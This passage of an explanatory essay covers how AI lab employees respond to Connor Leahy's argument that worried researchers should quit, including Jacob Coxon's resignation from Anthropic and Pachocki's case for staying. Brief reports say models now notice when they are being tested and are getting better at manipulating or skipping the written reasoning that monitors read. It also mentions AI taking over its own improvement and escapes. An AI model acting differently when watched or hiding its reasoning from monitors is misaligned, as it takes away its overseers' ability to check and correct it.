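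Anthropic's case, however, suggests that large numbers of worried staff are not enough to hold a lab to a promise that would hurt its business. The company supplied almost half the signatories of the July letter, yet The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that it had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. Carlsmith had warned against relying on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple its business. By December Amodei was asking for outside limits instead. His proposals for legislation included a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

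## How have people at the labs responded?

Direct replies to Leahy from lab staff are hard to find. The clearest are comments from 2023 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under Leahy and Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). In that essay, Leahy and Alfour accused people in AI safety of hiding their wish to stop AGI. They challenged any reader who believed that a saner world would stop all AGI progress to prove them wrong by writing so publicly.

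Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic then and still does three years later, wrote in response that if a magic button could stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he "would absolutely press that button."

This makes Hubinger close to a direct counterexample to Leahy's later claim that anyone who cared enough to want AGI not to exist would leave. Leahy could reply that wishing for a magic button requires no sacrifice, since it would stop every company at once and nobody would have to give up a job alone. But Leahy also wants to stop every company at once, so their disagreement is about what to do without the button.

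Hubinger thought scientists should say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but he didn't want them to call for a pause, because he thought a generic government pause would be bad policy. He compared this to climate change. Scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, he argued, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause, even though a magic button that halved consumption would probably solve the problem. The comparison depends on AGI having a better remedy than a pause, as climate change has clean energy, and Leahy doesn't think it does.

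The essay accused Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), of "the loudest silence." He replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that catastrophe would be less likely if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, but he expected such an agreement to require clearer evidence of danger. In a post from the same month, he wrote that a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly, but that a pause in the West alone might not. The post counts against the charge of silence, though he says he wrote it because several people had asked him to.

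Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, asked how people felt about the alternative wording "In an ideal world, we'd stop all AI progress." Another reader objected that nobody is to blame for falling short of an ideal, while "in a saner world" implies that people are behaving badly now. The difference matters because Hubinger and Christiano were willing to call a stop desirable, but Leahy wants people at the labs to admit that carrying on is wrong.

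### What would happen if the worried people left?

A commenter called 307th argued against refusal itself. Leahy talks about the benefits of a worldwide stop, 307th said, but individual researchers can't produce one by withdrawing. Plenty of companies don't take the danger seriously and would carry on, so 307th argued that the people left building AI would be the ones who cared least about the danger. 307th called capabilities work by worried people a reasonable way to make AI safer.

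Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, agreed with most of 307th's comment until that last claim. He thought cautious developers might make the difference if alignment turns out to be hard but possible. But on capabilities work he was closer to Leahy than to 307th, warning that the strategy "could easily be net bad if you advance capabilities a lot." He also thought it defensible to believe that alignment is close to impossible unless something changes dramatically.

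307th also told Leahy that the labs had made his campaign easier. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, their executives would have dismissed extinction as science fiction, and he would have had no worried chief executives to quote. Another reader replied that famous scientists already knew the arguments and would have raised the alarm once AI became impressive enough. Both accounts are plausible, and even if 307th is right, Leahy could still think that the labs did more harm by speeding up the race than good by giving him a few useful quotations.

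### Do his accusations drive away allies?

On LessWrong, where readers vote on posts and comments, the essay scored 30 and Christiano's reply scored 133. A comment by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the labs, called the essay misleading and "unnecessarily adversarial" and scored 103. Leahy and Gabe Alfour posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it scored minus 5. Forum votes are a crude measure, but these readers were the people the essay was meant to persuade.

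Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, objected that accusing someone of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because you can no longer take their words at face value. He was also unhappy about a truck that ControlAI, then an anonymous campaign, had sent around London's Parliament Square. The truck played a clip of Christiano giving a 50 percent chance of doom, and had a message on the back attacking responsible scaling policies, which Christiano supported. ControlAI's website soon listed Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company, as the campaign's director.

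Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the quotations on the truck were accurate and the video was decent advocacy, but he worried that viewers might assume the people quoted agreed with the rest of the campaign. Even if the clip was fair, using someone's fears to attack a policy they support is unlikely to make them an ally.

Joe Collman, another reader, agreed with much of the essay but thought the phrase "lying for personal gain" failed the essay's own test of honesty because it would predictably mislead readers. Collman wrote that most people would take "personal gain" to mean selfishness, although someone may seek influence to help everyone. Alfour answered that actions such as making money are for personal gain whatever the final goal, a meaning few readers would take from the phrase.

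Leahy and Alfour had expected to make enemies. They wrote that people who are "adversarially honest" lose influence in the short term, but that tactical silence does more harm, because it makes deception normal and keeps people who want to stop AGI from coordinating. One supporter added that a group with radical demands can make moderate ones look reasonable, which researchers on social movements call the radical flank effect. A commenter who had worked in animal advocacy doubted that other movements would have made progress by refusing to compromise. Leahy and Alfour called the moderates liars, though a movement may well need both moderates and radicals.

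The complaint about evasiveness had some basis. Habryka described a Senate hearing at which Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, answered "I don't know" when a senator asked about catastrophic risks from AI. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher whom the essay's accusations had not persuaded, at first thought this was weak evidence of dishonesty, because the senator seemed to be asking about timing. After other readers went through the exchange calmly and in more detail, he mostly agreed that Matheny had deliberately avoided discussing the risk.

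In a dialogue with Habryka, *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, Alfour himself recalled thinking that the essay was too aggressive for the site. He had also once asked Habryka to delete comments under a post by Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, including one that compared the company to the tobacco firm Philip Morris. Alfour thought a forum shouldn't invite people in and then let others insult them. According to Habryka, Hilton didn't want the comments removed.

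### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the AI industry, which is what Leahy says a worried researcher would do. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of data, so this was clearly capabilities work.

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduced Coxon's resignation post. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they must reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack." He wrote that trying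 to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better option existed.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He said the models were becoming harder to monitor, and that it had become "just a daily fact" of the work that they noticed when someone was testing them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake.

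He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep. Nolan reported that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money. He also attacked OpenAI, where he still has equity, which makes a selfish motive harder to argue.

Coxon objected, much as Leahy does, to private companies gambling with everyone's lives and to racing because others are racing. But Coxon's post doesn't mention Leahy, and he could easily have reached these views from what he saw at work. He was also more hopeful than Leahy about voluntary cooperation. He thought agreements among American labs had become more realistic since the attack on Hugging Face, though he said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

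He asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions." He did not tell them to quit, and they could call for different conditions while keeping their jobs. That makes his appeal easier for staff to accept than Leahy's remark that they would leave if they cared, and it gives them something they can do immediately.

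In early October Coxon testified before the New York City Council that companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes," according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits takes a less dark view of the recent break-ins. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, he describes them as mostly security incidents and suggests that better security may be the most achievable place to start. Better security could prevent some escapes, but it wouldn't settle whether a private company should build a system that can improve itself.

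### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger the same night, but he did not endorse all of Coxon's criticism. Axios quotes him as saying he believed Anthropic was "trying its best," even though it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He and Coxon may disagree less than this suggests, since a company can try its best to win a race safely and still be irresponsible to enter it.

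Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also responded, speaking only for himself. He said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them toward better behavior.

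Marks reports that senior staff at the labs are more worried than new recruits. This is one person's impression, and it could have several explanations. Senior people may know more about the risks or have more reason to think they can reduce them, and they usually have more money at stake in staying. Still, the report is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who are worried enough will leave, since many senior staff have had years to do so.

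Leahy could instead make the narrower claim that worried staff who stay don't want to stop AGI badly enough to give up their part in building it. That is probably true of many of them. It doesn't fit Hubinger well, given what he wrote about the magic button, unless Leahy assumes that anyone who really wanted to stop AGI would also agree with him about how to do it.

### What did more than 1,300 employees ask for?

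Coxon, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Nanda had all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from lab employees, which had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Such tools might include ways to check that a rival lab or country has slowed down.

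They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that society might need "the option to buy time," and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Six weeks later, Coxon went much further by calling for a possible ban on improving capabilities.

The list includes executives such as Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, as well as several people who work on pretraining at OpenAI, the kind of work Coxon gave up. Concern about the pace of AI therefore extends beyond the safety teams.

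Some signatories went further in their comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao, who founded EleutherAI with Leahy and now works at OpenAI, wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" toward AI that builds ever better AI, which he compared to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Nobody will stop alone, he wrote, so "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Leahy makes much the same argument, but he campaigns to outlaw what Gao's employer is trying to build.

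### Why OpenAI's chief scientist carries on

Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki (2026) gave an unusually full account in *An Alien Mind* of why someone who fears rapid progress would keep working on it. He says OpenAI realized around 2017 that progress depended on computing power, and sought much more of it because the company believed it could influence the effects of AGI only from the frontier. He gives a similar reason for OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Leahy objects to this reasoning most. Pachocki also says, however, that doing this work doesn't mean he thinks greatly speeding up research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

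Pachocki has two better arguments. The first is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems. He calls this the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, but adds that it mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is weaker if the labs building the defensive AI are also creating most of the danger.

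His second argument is that progress on safety has often come from progress on capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning models work through problems in writing before they answer, and researchers can check that writing for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. But Pachocki admits that reading the models' reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating it and can do more without writing it down.

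Pachocki hopes that labs will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The actions of his employer, OpenAI, aren't very consistent with this. Nolan reported that on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki published his essay, OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, also pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Pachocki may have had no say in the lobbying, but staff who want outside limits could begin by pressing their employers to stop opposing such limits, which they could do without resigning.
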